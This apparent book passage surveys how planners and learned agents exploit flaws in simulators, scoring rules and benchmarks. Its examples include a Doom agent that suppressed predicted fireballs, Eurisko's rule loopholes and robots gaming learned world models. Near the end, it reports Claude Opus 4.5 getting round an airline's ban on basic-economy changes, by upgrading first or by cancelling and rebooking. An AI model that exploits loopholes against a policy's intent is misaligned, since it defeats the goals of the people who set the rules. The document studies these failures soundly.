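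Borg and colleagues then ran each simulator's unsafe scenarios in the other simulator. Of the 229 that were unsafe in PreScan, only 78 (34%) were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. In another 106, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, and in the remaining 45 they did but PeVi detected the pedestrian. Of the 236 that were unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, however, 212 (90%) were also unsafe in PreScan. A team that had tested only the Pro-SiVIC scenarios in this way might have thought the simulators almost interchangeable.

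The apparent causes also differed between the simulators. In PreScan, most of the unsafe scenarios involved a fast car, while in Pro-SiVIC the pedestrian's direction and speed explained most of them. The only finding common to both was that PeVi failed in every scenario with the car travelling at 72 km/h or more. The pedestrian's distance from the warning area in front of the car was fairly similar in the two simulators, but the estimated time to collision, which depends on each simulator's model of the sensors, often differed greatly. Borg and colleagues therefore recommend scoring tests on quantities that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internal workings.

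Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, asked whether two general-purpose simulators together can predict failures better than either can alone. They used BeamNG, which models a car as flexible, and Udacity, which models it as rigid, to predict failures in a "digital twin", a simulator that closely imitates one particular vehicle, here a 1:16-scale self-driving model car. The car had to stay in its lane on computer-generated roads. They grouped the roads by how many bends they had and how tight the bends were. For each group, they multiplied the failure rates in BeamNG and Udacity, so the combined prediction was high only if the car often failed in both.

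The comparison covered three neural networks, each trained on two kinds of image. In four of the six cases, the combined prediction correlated better with failures in the twin than either simulator's prediction alone. The best combined correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. With images altered to look like photographs, the combined correlations were only 0.42 to 0.46. In one group of roads with three bends, the car failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG or the twin, so multiplying the failure rates correctly removed a false alarm. The same rule would hide a real failure that appeared in only one simulator. Multiplying the rates suits engineers who have few real trials and want to use them on the most likely failures. Someone deciding whether a plan is safe should investigate a failure in either simulator.

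*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a search for roads on which a lane-keeping system failed in both of two simulators. The researchers then drove those roads five times in a third simulator, which the search had not used, and counted a failure as confirmed only if the car failed all five times. On average, about 70% of the failures they checked were confirmed.

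Confirmation rates varied widely around that average. For two of the three lane-keeping systems, Udacity confirmed 98% or more of the failures that BeamNG and Donkey, the model car's simulator, had both produced, but for the third it confirmed only about a quarter. Even the high figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and so are not fully independent. The simulated car in Udacity also steered less sharply than those in the other simulators, and Sorokin and colleagues suggest that this made Udacity look more reliable as a check than it was. A simulator in which cars fail easily will confirm almost any failure, and the same problem arises when plans are checked in a simulator where they succeed easily.

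None of these three studies involved a physical vehicle. Biagiola and colleagues rely on earlier work in which the twin's steering closely matched the real model car's, but matching steering does not guarantee matching failures. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) did compare a small physical car with its digital twin, and identified conditions under which failures did not carry over from one to the other. Eaton's ten kicks are therefore the most direct evidence here on how well a second simulator predicts failure on a real machine.

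### What each result means

If the same plan under the same conditions wins in one simulator and loses in another, at least one of the simulators is wrong. The result alone doesn't show which, and the error may be in the simulator used for the check. For example, if a team trained a robot in another engine to put cans in baskets and then tested it in PhysX, the false contacts that Zhou and colleagues found in PhysX could throw the can out of the basket and make a sound policy look like an exploit.

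Changing one setting at a time can help find the cause of a score drop between simulators. In *∇Mimic* (2026), humanoid policies trained by an existing method scored 0.87 in the simulator they had trained in and 0.75 in a new one. Switching on collisions between the robot's own body parts in the original simulator lowered the score there to 0.75 too. The drop therefore came from a missing constraint, like those in the hide-and-seek arena, and not from the change of physics engine: the original set-up had let the robot's limbs pass through one another. When both engines used the same robot model and settings, fully trained policies from the new method scored almost exactly the same in each.

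Testing in both directions also helps. *UniLab* (2026) takes two policies, each trained in a different engine, and runs both in each engine for 100 episodes. If both policies do worse in the same engine, the task is probably harder there. If each does worse in the engine it wasn't trained in, both probably depend on details of their own engine. Running the reference plan alongside the planner's plan also helps, as it does when testers change the physics.

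Deciding which simulator to trust usually requires real data from a similar task. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared success rates in IsaacLab, a robot-training framework, with those on a real robot. The correlation was 0.65 for pushing a block but only 0.24 for routing a rope. An engineer might reasonably trust IsaacLab's results over another simulator's for block pushing, but would need another reason to do so for rope routing.

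*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a second measure that is closer to the definition of exploitation. It penalises a simulator for ranking two policies in the wrong order, in proportion to the gap in their real-world performance. IsaacLab scored 0.20 on the block and 0.27 on the rope, where zero would mean no reversals.

Without real data, some testers decide beforehand to trust the more detailed simulator. *SimFusion* (2026), a method for testing automated driving, uses a fast, simple simulator to help find failures, then repeats every failure in a detailed one because the simple one can be unreliable. This is sensible if the detailed simulator is more accurate about whatever decides the outcome. But extra detail in the scenery or the car's suspension would not reveal that a riverbed is soft if both simulators treat it as hard.

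When a plan wins in both simulators, the test has ruled out flaws that only one of them has as the cause. If a robot jumps equally high in MuJoCo and PhysX, a bug in one engine's collision code probably isn't responsible. The result is much weaker evidence against an omission, because a fact missing from both simulators can't affect the plan in either.

Testers have to keep the second simulator out of training, just as they do with changes to the physics. In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a team trained a robot in IsaacLab and then trained it further in a MuJoCo model that they had checked against the hardware, so success in MuJoCo was no longer an independent check. Lei and colleagues trained humanoid policies in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis together and kept MuJoCo for testing. The success rate in MuJoCo was 52.8% better than after training in Isaac Sim alone. They also prove that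 a blend of simulators has a smaller reality gap than any single one, but only by assuming that some blend is closer to the real world than each simulator is. A blend can't include something that every simulator leaves out, such as mud.

### The work of translation, and false alarms

Moving a test between simulators can take longer than running it. Borg and colleagues needed a two-month research visit to transfer their search and the PeVi system from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC, even with help from the original lead developer. The scenes still differed afterward: the pedestrians looked and moved differently, and mountains hid the horizon in Pro-SiVIC. The link between Pro-SiVIC and PeVi also lost a fifth of its messages, so the researchers ran each scenario 20 times and used the most common result. Sorokin and colleagues needed separate Windows and Linux computers for one pair of simulators, and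 their searches took about 1,395 hours in total.

Robot simulators may measure angles in different units, use different frames of reference and scale motor commands differently. Any of these differences can make a robot fall over even when its policy is good. Lei and colleagues write one description of the robot, including its masses, friction and motors, and translate it for each simulator. This prevents many false alarms, but it also copies any mistake in the description, such as a wrong leg mass, into every simulator, so the results can agree and still be wrong. A tester can reduce this risk by having someone else remeasure the most important values for the second simulator.

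A simulator can also give different results for the same test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that several widely used simulators do this, partly because they run many processes at once. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA, a popular open-source simulator, were potentially unreliable in this way. A single win in one simulator and a single loss in another may therefore mean very little. The tester should first repeat the plan in each simulator to see how much the results vary.

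Disagreement is also more likely when a plan is close to the limit of what is possible. Sorokin and colleagues trained a program to predict which roads their simulators would disagree about, and the roads it predicted lay between those where the car passed and those where it failed. A planner that maximises speed tends to choose plans near such limits, so even a plan that wins without exploiting a flaw may fail in another simulator. One way to check is to slow the plan down slightly. If the slower version still beats the reference plan in both simulators, the original probably failed because it had too little margin.

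## When the simulator is itself a learned model

A physics engine applies the same laws of motion everywhere, including in situations its programmers never considered, but a learned simulator's predictions depend on its training data. They are good near the recorded situations and become unreliable further away, and a planner has no reason to stay near those situations.

Suppose a neural network learns from the records of 500 convoy trips to forecast how well a plan will work. Nearly all of the convoys took the highway, and a few took the ford in dry summers with three or four trucks. The network's forecasts for the highway will be accurate, but its forecast for 20 trucks at the ford in spring is an extrapolation, which may be too high or too low. A planner that compares thousands of untried plans will tend to pick one with a forecast that is much too high, just as the best of many noisy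 scores is usually too high.

The errors can also compound. A learned simulator usually takes the state it predicted at one step as its input for the next, so a slightly unrealistic state can lead to a less realistic one. *RENEW* (2026) calls exploitation the central vulnerability of training in a learned model.

Planning only a short way ahead limits the damage from errors in the learned model. The planner in *Dream-MPC* (2026) predicts a few steps, carries out one action, observes the result and plans again. On a simulated two-link pendulum task, its predicted and actual returns differed little over 30 test runs, probably because of the short horizon and the constant replanning. Both protections are missing when a commander has to commit to a whole plan in advance.

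### Agents that learned to put out fireballs

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives the best-known early example. It uses a task from the video game *Doom* in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The player scores a point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100, and an average score above 750 counts as solving the task. The researchers recorded a program playing at random, then trained one neural network to compress each image and a second to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. They then used an evolutionary search to train a small controller entirely inside the predicted game.

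In early experiments, the controller found movements that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some runs. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a particular way. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also had access to the prediction network's internal memory, whereas an ordinary player sees only the screen, so the search could find movements that manipulated that memory directly.

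Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the predicted game more random. Their network gives probabilities for several possible next images, and a setting called the temperature determines how often the less likely ones occur. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
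| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. The controller got a nearly perfect score in the learned game, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which averages 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the fireballs were harder to predict than real ones, and a controller that could survive them did well in the real game. At 1.30, the learned game was so difficult that the controller learned less.

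The score in the learned game keeps falling as the temperature rises, so it can't be used to identify 1.15 as the best setting. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify it because they could test in the real game.

A learned simulator can also produce text. In an example from *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a language model simulates a text adventure, and the player tries dancing in a closet. The simulator replies that dancing is impossible there, then adds ten points to the score. The player begins the next move by noting that dancing in the closet earned points. A language model that umpires a wargame could make the same kind of mistake.

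### An audit of a simulator for a walking robot

*Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) describes a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. It predicts the robot's next state 50 times a second from the last 32 states and joint commands. The researchers trained it on 6 million steps of simulated motion, and policies that learned to walk inside it also walked on the physical robot. Early in training, the predicted rewards were higher than the true ones because the policy was exploiting small optimistic errors. The gap then narrowed, probably in part because the method keeps retraining the learned simulator on new runs collected outside it.

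In November 2026 Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, completed a detailed audit of this system, titled *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. Li and colleagues had released one trained model and ten 20-second recordings of simulated walking. Singh rebuilt the network, trained new copies on the recordings, and trained walking policies in both the released model and the copies. To test the policies, Singh built a separate model of the robot by hand in MuJoCo. A walking policy that Li and colleagues had released fell in only 1 of 80 runs in the MuJoCo model, so that model was at least good enough for a sound policy to walk in.

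In a pilot study, policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators earned average returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in those simulators. A policy trained in the released model earned 2.07 there. In the physics model, the first three policies fell in every run, while the fourth fell in 10% of runs. Anyone choosing by simulated return would have rejected the only policy that could walk. The returns are not perfectly comparable, because training in the released model subtracts a penalty for uncertain predictions, which the rebuilt simulators lacked. The 10% was also somewhat lucky, since two policies that Singh later trained in the released model fell in 37% of runs on average.

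Singh then investigated why the rebuilt simulators had failed. They were accurate on recordings held back from training, but none of the 10,000 recorded steps included a fall, so the networks had no example to learn from. At most 0.2% of the simulated runs ended in a fall. Even when Singh gave the simulators the true history of a robot that would fall within a fifth of a second, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The recordings also covered few speeds and turns, so only about 13% of the walking commands used in policy training were close to a recorded one.

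With no falls to avoid, the policies strayed far from normal walking. Their simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of Li and colleagues' own policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released model. The convoy network is similar, because its training data include no stuck trucks and so give it no basis for predicting one.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

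One way to keep a planner near the data is to train several networks on the same recordings and measure how much their predictions differ. Near the recordings, they should agree because they have all learned the same facts. Far away, each extrapolates in its own way. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, use five predictors and replace the reward r at each step with

r − λu,

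where u is the disagreement between the predictors and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their paper defines u as a variance, but Singh found that their code uses the standard deviation, which the first author confirmed was the intention.

Suppose five networks predict that 20, 19, 18, 17 and 11 trucks will arrive by the ford. The average is 17 and the standard deviation is 3.2, so with λ = 1 the ford scores 17 − 3.2 = 13.8. For the highway, they predict 17, 16, 16, 16 and 15, an average of 16 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the highway scores 15.4. Without the penalty, the planner would have chosen the ford.

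The penalty works only if its strength, λ, is right. When Li and colleagues set λ to 0.5 or less, policies got high rewards in the learned simulator but collided with things or could not walk when tested outside it. At 2 or more, the robot often stood still or made tiny movements, because standing still is easy to predict, while at 1 it walked. They then trained a policy on about an hour of recordings from the physical robot, without a physics engine, and it walked on the hardware. Those recordings contained no falls either, and the penalty helped by discouraging the policy from leaving the narrow range of good walking they covered.

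Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share. If every recorded ford crossing took place in a dry summer, all five networks might predict 19 trucks, and the penalty would be zero. Separate networks can make the same mistakes, as the programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The predictors in the released ANYmal model aren't fully separate, because each shares 89% of its parameters with the others. Singh trained five independent networks instead and found that their disagreement was twice as well calibrated 100 steps ahead, though still much too small.

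The released model's disagreement ranks errors well but underestimates their size. At 100 steps, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, where 1 would mean that larger disagreement always went with larger error. But if the disagreement were a correct standard deviation, about 68% of outcomes would be within that distance of the prediction, and only 4.6% were. To cover 68%, Singh had to multiply it by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 at 100 steps. A single λ can't correct for both, so a penalty strong enough at the start of a run is too weak by the end.

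A large penalty for disagreement can also reward a policy for ending the run early. If a robot earns 1 point per step for walking but loses 1.5 for disagreement, it loses 50 points overall by walking for 100 steps and only half a point by falling immediately. Singh saw this in a new simulator trained on 6 million steps from the physics model. Over 2,000 rounds of training, the policy's simulated runs shrank from 228 steps to 1. Singh attributes part of the problem to design mistakes, including too little training and too little weight on errors in quantities such as body tilt. In another attempt, a five-predictor simulator trained on the original recordings produced one policy that stood still and one that fell in every run.

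Some systems use a gate instead of a penalty and train only on simulated experience that seems reliable. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes the same trade-off for gates. A strict gate discards useful experience, while a loose one admits states the simulator can't predict. The survey also notes that when experience passes the gate, this doesn't show that the policy will do better in reality.

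### Testing the simulator with a trusted policy

Singh's results don't support the reasonable expectation that a better-informed simulator will produce better policies. In the main study, Singh fine-tuned the released model, retraining it slightly on data from the physics model in which the policies would be tested. This produced 18 altered copies, and Singh trained two or three policies in each.

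Singh scored the policies on how well they followed commands to move and turn, giving zero for every step after a fall. This score replaced an earlier measure that had ranked two simulators third and fourth out of nine even though their policies only stood still. On the new score, Li and colleagues' own policy got 0.942 and a policy that stood still got 0.069. A simulator failed if most of its policies scored below 0.15.

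All 18 copies predicted the physics model better than the released model did, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them failed. At the original learning rate, all eight copies fine-tuned for 20 or 80 steps failed, while three of the four fine-tuned for 5 steps did not. The three copies with the lowest one-step error all failed.

Singh doesn't know why the more accurate copies were worse. Accuracy on recorded walking may not predict accuracy in the states a policy visits while it is still learning. Policies also train on simulated runs of 100 steps, and only two of the copies were more accurate than the released model that far ahead. But long-range accuracy isn't sufficient. One simulator that Singh trained from scratch was more accurate than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but a policy known to walk fell in 39% of its simulated runs there.

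That last result comes from a different check, in which an engineer runs a *trusted policy*, one already known to work, inside the learned simulator. If the policy stumbles there but walks in the real world, the simulator is wrong about ordinary walking. Singh ran Li and colleagues' policy in each simulator and measured how well it followed commands and how much the five predictors disagreed while it walked. These two measures gave the best rankings of the released model and its 18 copies. Their rank correlations with the walking scores of the policies trained in those simulators were 0.79 and 0.84. One-step and eight-step accuracy tended to rank the simulators in the wrong order.

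The evidence for the test is still limited. Singh fixed the rules for judging the results before training the policies, and under those rules the main questions were "not settled". The trusted-policy result was a secondary one. All 19 simulators were versions of the same model, so the test may only have measured how much each differed from the one in which the trusted policy learned to walk. The study covered one robot with one gait on flat ground, using a hand-built physics model and no hardware trials. Singh trained the policies on a 2017 laptop, with a training budget too small to produce a really good walker.

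A simulator can also pass this test and still be exploitable. In the convoy example, the highway plan is the trusted one, and the simulator correctly predicts that 16 trucks will arrive. Its error is in how it models the riverbed, which the highway plan doesn't use. Failing the test is a good reason to reject a learned simulator, but passing it is evidence only about the situations that the trusted policy visits. A team with no working policy can't run the test at all.

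### Training the simulator against a policy that looks for its errors

Most learned simulators train to minimise their average prediction error. Suppose 99% of the recorded convoys took the highway, which the simulator predicts perfectly, and 1% took the ford, where it predicts eight trucks too many. The average error is only 0.08 trucks, but the planner will choose the ford. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose minimising the worst error that any policy could expose. With J(A; W) and J(A; S) again standing for policy A's expected return in the world and in the simulator, the objective is

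min over S of max over A of |J(A; W) − J(A; S)|.

This is a game in which one player chooses the policy with the largest gap between its simulated and real scores, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that gap. In the convoy simulator, the first player would choose the ford crossing, where the gap is eight trucks, and the second would have to correct the simulated riverbed.

A simulator that did well in this game would limit how much a planner could lose. If every plan's score is within one truck of its real result, the plan that wins in the simulator delivers at most two trucks fewer than the plan that is actually best, since the winner's score may be one too high and the best plan's score one too low. The simulator would still rank some worse plans above better ones, since *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable, but they would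 be small.

Nobody can compare every policy's real and simulated returns, so Dann and colleagues replace the first player's task with an easier one. They give a policy a reward at each step equal to the simulator's error in predicting the next state, then train it to collect as much error as possible while acting in the world. They prove that

largest gap ≤ γ × L × E,

where γ is the discount factor, E is the most error that any policy can collect, and L measures how strongly a small change of state can affect later rewards. They measure the error as a distance between the predicted and real outcomes, so a wheel that is a millimetre out of place counts as a small error, unlike in the safe-horizon formula.

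The paper calls this result a duality, but the inequality holds in only one direction. A policy can accumulate a lot of error without affecting the score, for example by watching leaves that the simulator animates wrongly. So the search will find the simulator's mistakes, but not necessarily the ones a planner would exploit.

The training method repeats a cycle:

1. The current error-seeking policy acts in the world and records what happens.
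2. A second network, called the critic, learns to tell real next states from the simulator's predictions.
3. The simulator learns to make predictions that the critic can't tell from real outcomes.
4. The error-seeking policy trains on the critic's estimates of where the simulator is still wrong.

For the average of the simulators produced over all the rounds, Dann and colleagues prove that

largest gap ≤ γ × L × κ × (e + c).

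Here e is the average error that the critic measures, and c allows for the critic's own imperfections. The coverage constant, κ, is the largest ratio between how often any policy could visit a situation and how often the training data does. If the ford accounts for 1% of the data and some plan spends half its time there, κ is at least 50. If the data never includes the ford, κ is infinite and there is no guarantee. The error-seeking policy is meant to prevent this by collecting data in neglected places, but the proof assumes good coverage in every round and doesn't show that the policy achieves it.

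One set of experiments started with data that under-represented difficult events such as ground contact and joints hitting their limits. Across five simulated control tasks, the method reduced the error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. On the simplest task, a pendulum, the error in difficult situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. A planner would probably be safer in the simulator trained with the method, despite its worse average accuracy. However, the method could collect more data where it was needed, while the ordinary simulators had only the original data, so the extra data may explain much of the improvement.

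Another experiment comes closer to measuring exploitation. Each method learned a simulator from a million steps in the real task. The researchers then trained a new policy using only that simulator and tested the policy in the real task. Policies from the new method came close to the best possible return on all four tasks. Policies from the ordinary method, which collected data with a reward-seeking policy and minimised average error, failed on three of the four. Because the methods differed in both data collection and training objective, the experiment can't show which was responsible for the better results.

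The "real" task in these experiments was itself a physics simulation, where a fall does no damage. On a physical robot, an error-seeking policy would try movements that the simulator predicts badly, and a million steps at ANYmal's 50 per second would take more than five hours. A military staff could not collect such data, because it would have to send real convoys into the river. Dann and colleagues leave for future work the cases where designers can't freely choose which data to collect.

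## Expert review of winning strategies

An expert can check a plan against facts that no simulator includes. An army engineer who has seen the river turn to mud every spring would probably reject the ford plan at once, even if every available simulator treated the riverbed as hard. Expert review also requires no recorded data or real trial, so a military staff can use it on a plan it cannot rehearse.

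If the engineer objects to a plan, the staff conclude that it relies on something impossible. This is justified only if plans that look odd to this engineer usually do. If the engineer doesn't object, the staff conclude that the plan is sound, which assumes that the engineer would have seen any part that relies on a simulator flaw and found it odd.

### Rock layouts that nobody could believe

To find oil, geophysicists set off an explosion near the surface, record the echoes from below, and work out what arrangement of rock would produce them. *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, 1999) applied evolutionary search to this problem. Each candidate was a map of how fast sound travels at every point underground.

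In *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*, Schoenauer and Sebag describe two ways to score such a map. The first simulates the waves travelling through it and compares the simulated echoes with the recorded ones. The second, called semblance, uses the map to turn the recordings into images of the underground. The reflections in these images line up horizontally if the map is right. The team began with semblance, which took about a tenth of the computing time and which the geophysicists considered more robust.

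The recordings in this test came from an artificial underground, so the team knew the correct map, but the search found maps that scored better. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the experimenters were delighted with the scores until an expert looked at the maps, which showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. The expert said that nobody with even a little experience of seismic data could mistake them for a solution.

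The fault was in the scoring rule rather than in a simulator, but an expert can catch either kind. This case was close to ideal for expert review because the expert could see the whole solution in one picture, the fault made the picture absurd, and the known answer confirmed the expert's judgment.

Geophysicists had also approved the scoring rule without foreseeing what maps a search would produce with it. They knew that the speed of sound doesn't jump sharply from one block of rock to the next, and that deep rock is never slow. This knowledge is easy to apply to a finished map, but Schoenauer and Sebag report that it was very hard to build into the search.

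Simulating the waves on a coarse grid eliminated the absurd maps, but doing so on a realistic grid took too long. The team therefore alternated between scoring maps by semblance for 5 to 10 generations and by wave simulation for 2 to 5. The best maps had an average error of about 12%, and less than 5% over three-quarters of the area. The expert had exposed the problem, but fixing it took a second scoring method because no expert could have inspected 20,000 candidates.

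### How Eurisko won two fleet-design tournaments

The fleets designed by the program Eurisko were harder for reviewers to judge. *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* describes how Lenat used Eurisko to enter Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in the *Traveller* science-fiction series. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships, and the fleets then fight. The rules fill more than 100 pages, and players choose about 50 features for each ship, including armour, engines, fuel and weapons. The tactics are mostly trivial, so the better-designed fleet usually wins.

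Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had never played the game or seen anyone play it. He typed in the rules as 146 concepts and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each fairly fast, moderately armoured and equipped with one enormous gun. The game's designers had calculated that about 20 such giants would be the best fleet. Eurisko then repeated a cycle:

1. It changed the number, size or equipment of the ships in a fleet and discarded any fleet that broke the rules.
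2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It listed the differences between the winner and the loser and turned them into possible design rules, such as a preference for thicker armour.
4. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If several survived, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight.
5. It used the rules that remained to guide the next changes.

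Lenat left Eurisko running overnight. Each morning he deleted the design rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked, so a human reviewed the search throughout. He gives himself 60% of the credit for the result and Eurisko 40%. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000.

Lenat took a fleet of 96 ships to the national tournament in California in July 1981. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with dozens of small weapons and no big gun. Almost all the other players brought about 20 huge, agile ships. In a typical battle, the opposing fleet sank 15 of Eurisko's ships in the first exchange and lost 5 of its own, which left 81 against 15. After the next exchange it was 70 against 11, and two exchanges later it was 46 against 1.

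The fleet also contained a tiny, unarmed and extremely agile ship. Eurisko had found this design by accident, when the last ship of a beaten fleet was a lifeboat that the enemy could not hit, round after round. The opponent in the final had slow, heavily armoured ships too, but nothing that could hit the tiny ship. Lenat pointed out that if Eurisko began to lose, it could leave that ship at the front, withdraw the others for repairs, and restart the battle as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered without fighting.

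Several of the fleet's advantages came from details of the rules:

- **Crew.** A hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, and the ship fought on at full strength.
- **Lasers.** Most of the ships carried a single laser. It was useless as a weapon, but under the damage rules it absorbed enemy fire.
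- **Fuel ships.** Every fleet had to hold back a certain share of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko's tenders were warships, which changed places with damaged ships from the front. The rules allowed this, but Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, says that players had done it only in desperation, near the end of battles that were almost stalemates.
- **Fighters.** These small craft normally travelled on a carrier. Eurisko gave each one just enough equipment to make the journey alone, then had it drop the equipment.

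For 1982, the organisers banned the self-transporting fighters and the repair of damaged ships, and slowed the exchange of places with fuel tenders. Lenat reports that these changes created more loopholes than they closed. Eurisko's new fleet consisted mainly of very fast ships with no armour, and included one that sank itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the whole fleet's agility. Eurisko won again, although experienced players jeered at its fleet, as they had in 1981 over its lack of large weapons.

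Johnson reports that the organisers published the final 1982 rules only about a week before the tournament, too late for Eurisko to design a fleet from scratch. Lenat credits the second win to general lessons the program had kept from the first year, such as choosing values that were nearly but not quite extreme. The organisers then told him they would end the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won in 1983, and he withdrew.

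### Loophole or good play

Eurisko's simulated battles followed the tournament's rules closely enough that these fleets won in the tournament as well as in simulation. For the purpose of winning the tournament, then, they did not exploit a simulator flaw. In 1981, a similar but less extreme fleet came second, so the general approach was open to other entrants.

If the rules are supposed to represent warfare, the second condition for exploitation is met if the fleet would do worse than an ordinary one in a real battle. This can't be checked, because nobody has fought a space battle. Lenat himself calls Eurisko's discoveries unrealistic loopholes and expects few of them to apply to real naval design.

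A reviewer can still take the advantages one at a time and ask what the rule behind each is meant to represent. The crew rule is presumably a rough model of a hit killing many people. No weapon kills 270 people on one ship and only one on another because the second ship started with 101, so this advantage would disappear under any realistic rule. Using warships to carry fuel might be sensible in a real fleet, depending on how long they took to change places. Preferring many cheap ships to a few expensive ones might also be good advice, or it might depend on how the game prices armour. A single verdict on the whole design would hide any mix of loopholes and good ideas.

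The players who jeered were right that the fleet looked like no navy they knew, but they expected it to lose. They complained about the missing big guns, whereas one of the clearest loopholes was in the size of the crew, where two spare people look like a normal precaution. Reviewers would probably have had no complaint if a conventional fleet of 20 giant ships had used the same trick.

The ford plan has the same problem. On a map it looks like a convoy taking a shortcut, so an officer who doesn't know the river has no reason to question it. The staff need a reviewer who understands what the simulator gets wrong, but they have to choose reviewers before they know what that is.

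### Odd plans that were right

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win. Google reported after the match that DeepMind had estimated from its data a 1 in 10,000 probability that a human would have played the move.

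AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol didn't exploit a simulator flaw, since the rules of Go are the same on a computer as on a board. The move looked wrong because people hadn't learned to play it. DeepMind estimated that a human would play Lee's move 78 in the fourth game just as rarely, and it won him that game. Most moves that a human would play once in 10,000 times are surely bad, but a strong planner doesn't choose among them at random.

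The commentators were sometimes right to be suspicious, however. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a running account of the match, describes AlphaGo's reply to Lee's move 78 as an error, and AlphaGo lost that game. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made an early move that looked like a mistake but might have been a good new idea. It won, but the result didn't settle which it was. The robot that walked on its elbows is another case in which a strange plan worked.

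An expert's objection is stronger evidence of an exploit when exploits make up a larger share of the planner's winning plans. Suppose an expert objects to 80% of exploits and 20% of sound plans. If 10 of 100 winning plans are exploits, the expert objects to 8 of them and to 18 of the 90 sound plans, so only 8 of 26 objections (31%) are correct. If 50 of the 100 are exploits, 40 of 50 objections (80%) are correct, but 10 of the 50 plans the expert approves are exploits, compared with 2 of 74 in the first case. A stronger planner is likely to find more flaws and also more sound plans that nobody has thought of, so the share of exploits could rise or fall.

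### An airline ticket and two verdicts

Reviewers sometimes agree about what a plan does but disagree about whether it is acceptable. One section of τ2-bench, which tests AI models as customer-service agents, gives the model an airline's written policy and a simulated customer. Passengers with basic economy tickets may not change their flights, and the test expects the model to refuse such requests. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, noticed that the policy lets any passenger change cabin and lets passengers in higher cabins change flights, so it proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flight.

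The test marked this as a failure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and notes that the customer pays more for it. The model's system card, a technical report, is more critical. It describes the upgrade as a loophole that leads to an outcome the policy was meant to prevent, and mentions that the model sometimes added an optional downgrade afterwards. The model used a second loophole by cancelling the ticket and making a new booking, on the grounds that this was not a "modification".

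The case is a false alarm only if the airline is willing to allow changes for passengers who pay for an upgrade. If it wants to prevent changes altogether, the model's failing grade was correct. The reviewer can't settle this by studying the plan more closely and has to ask whoever wrote the policy. When Anthropic reworded the policy to say it was meant to prevent every route to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes.

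Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline section, on which the model's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. The corrections also fixed other mistakes in the tasks and grading, so the loopholes explain only part of the rise. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a cleaned-up version of the test's predecessor, keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. Princeton HAL dropped some of the others because their answer keys contained errors or contradicted the airline's policy. An answer key is an expert review written in advance, so it can't allow for a solution that nobody has thought of yet.

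### Reviewers who trust the computer

Reviewers can also be too willing to approve. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation with too little checking. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by giving 27 radiologists suggested readings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

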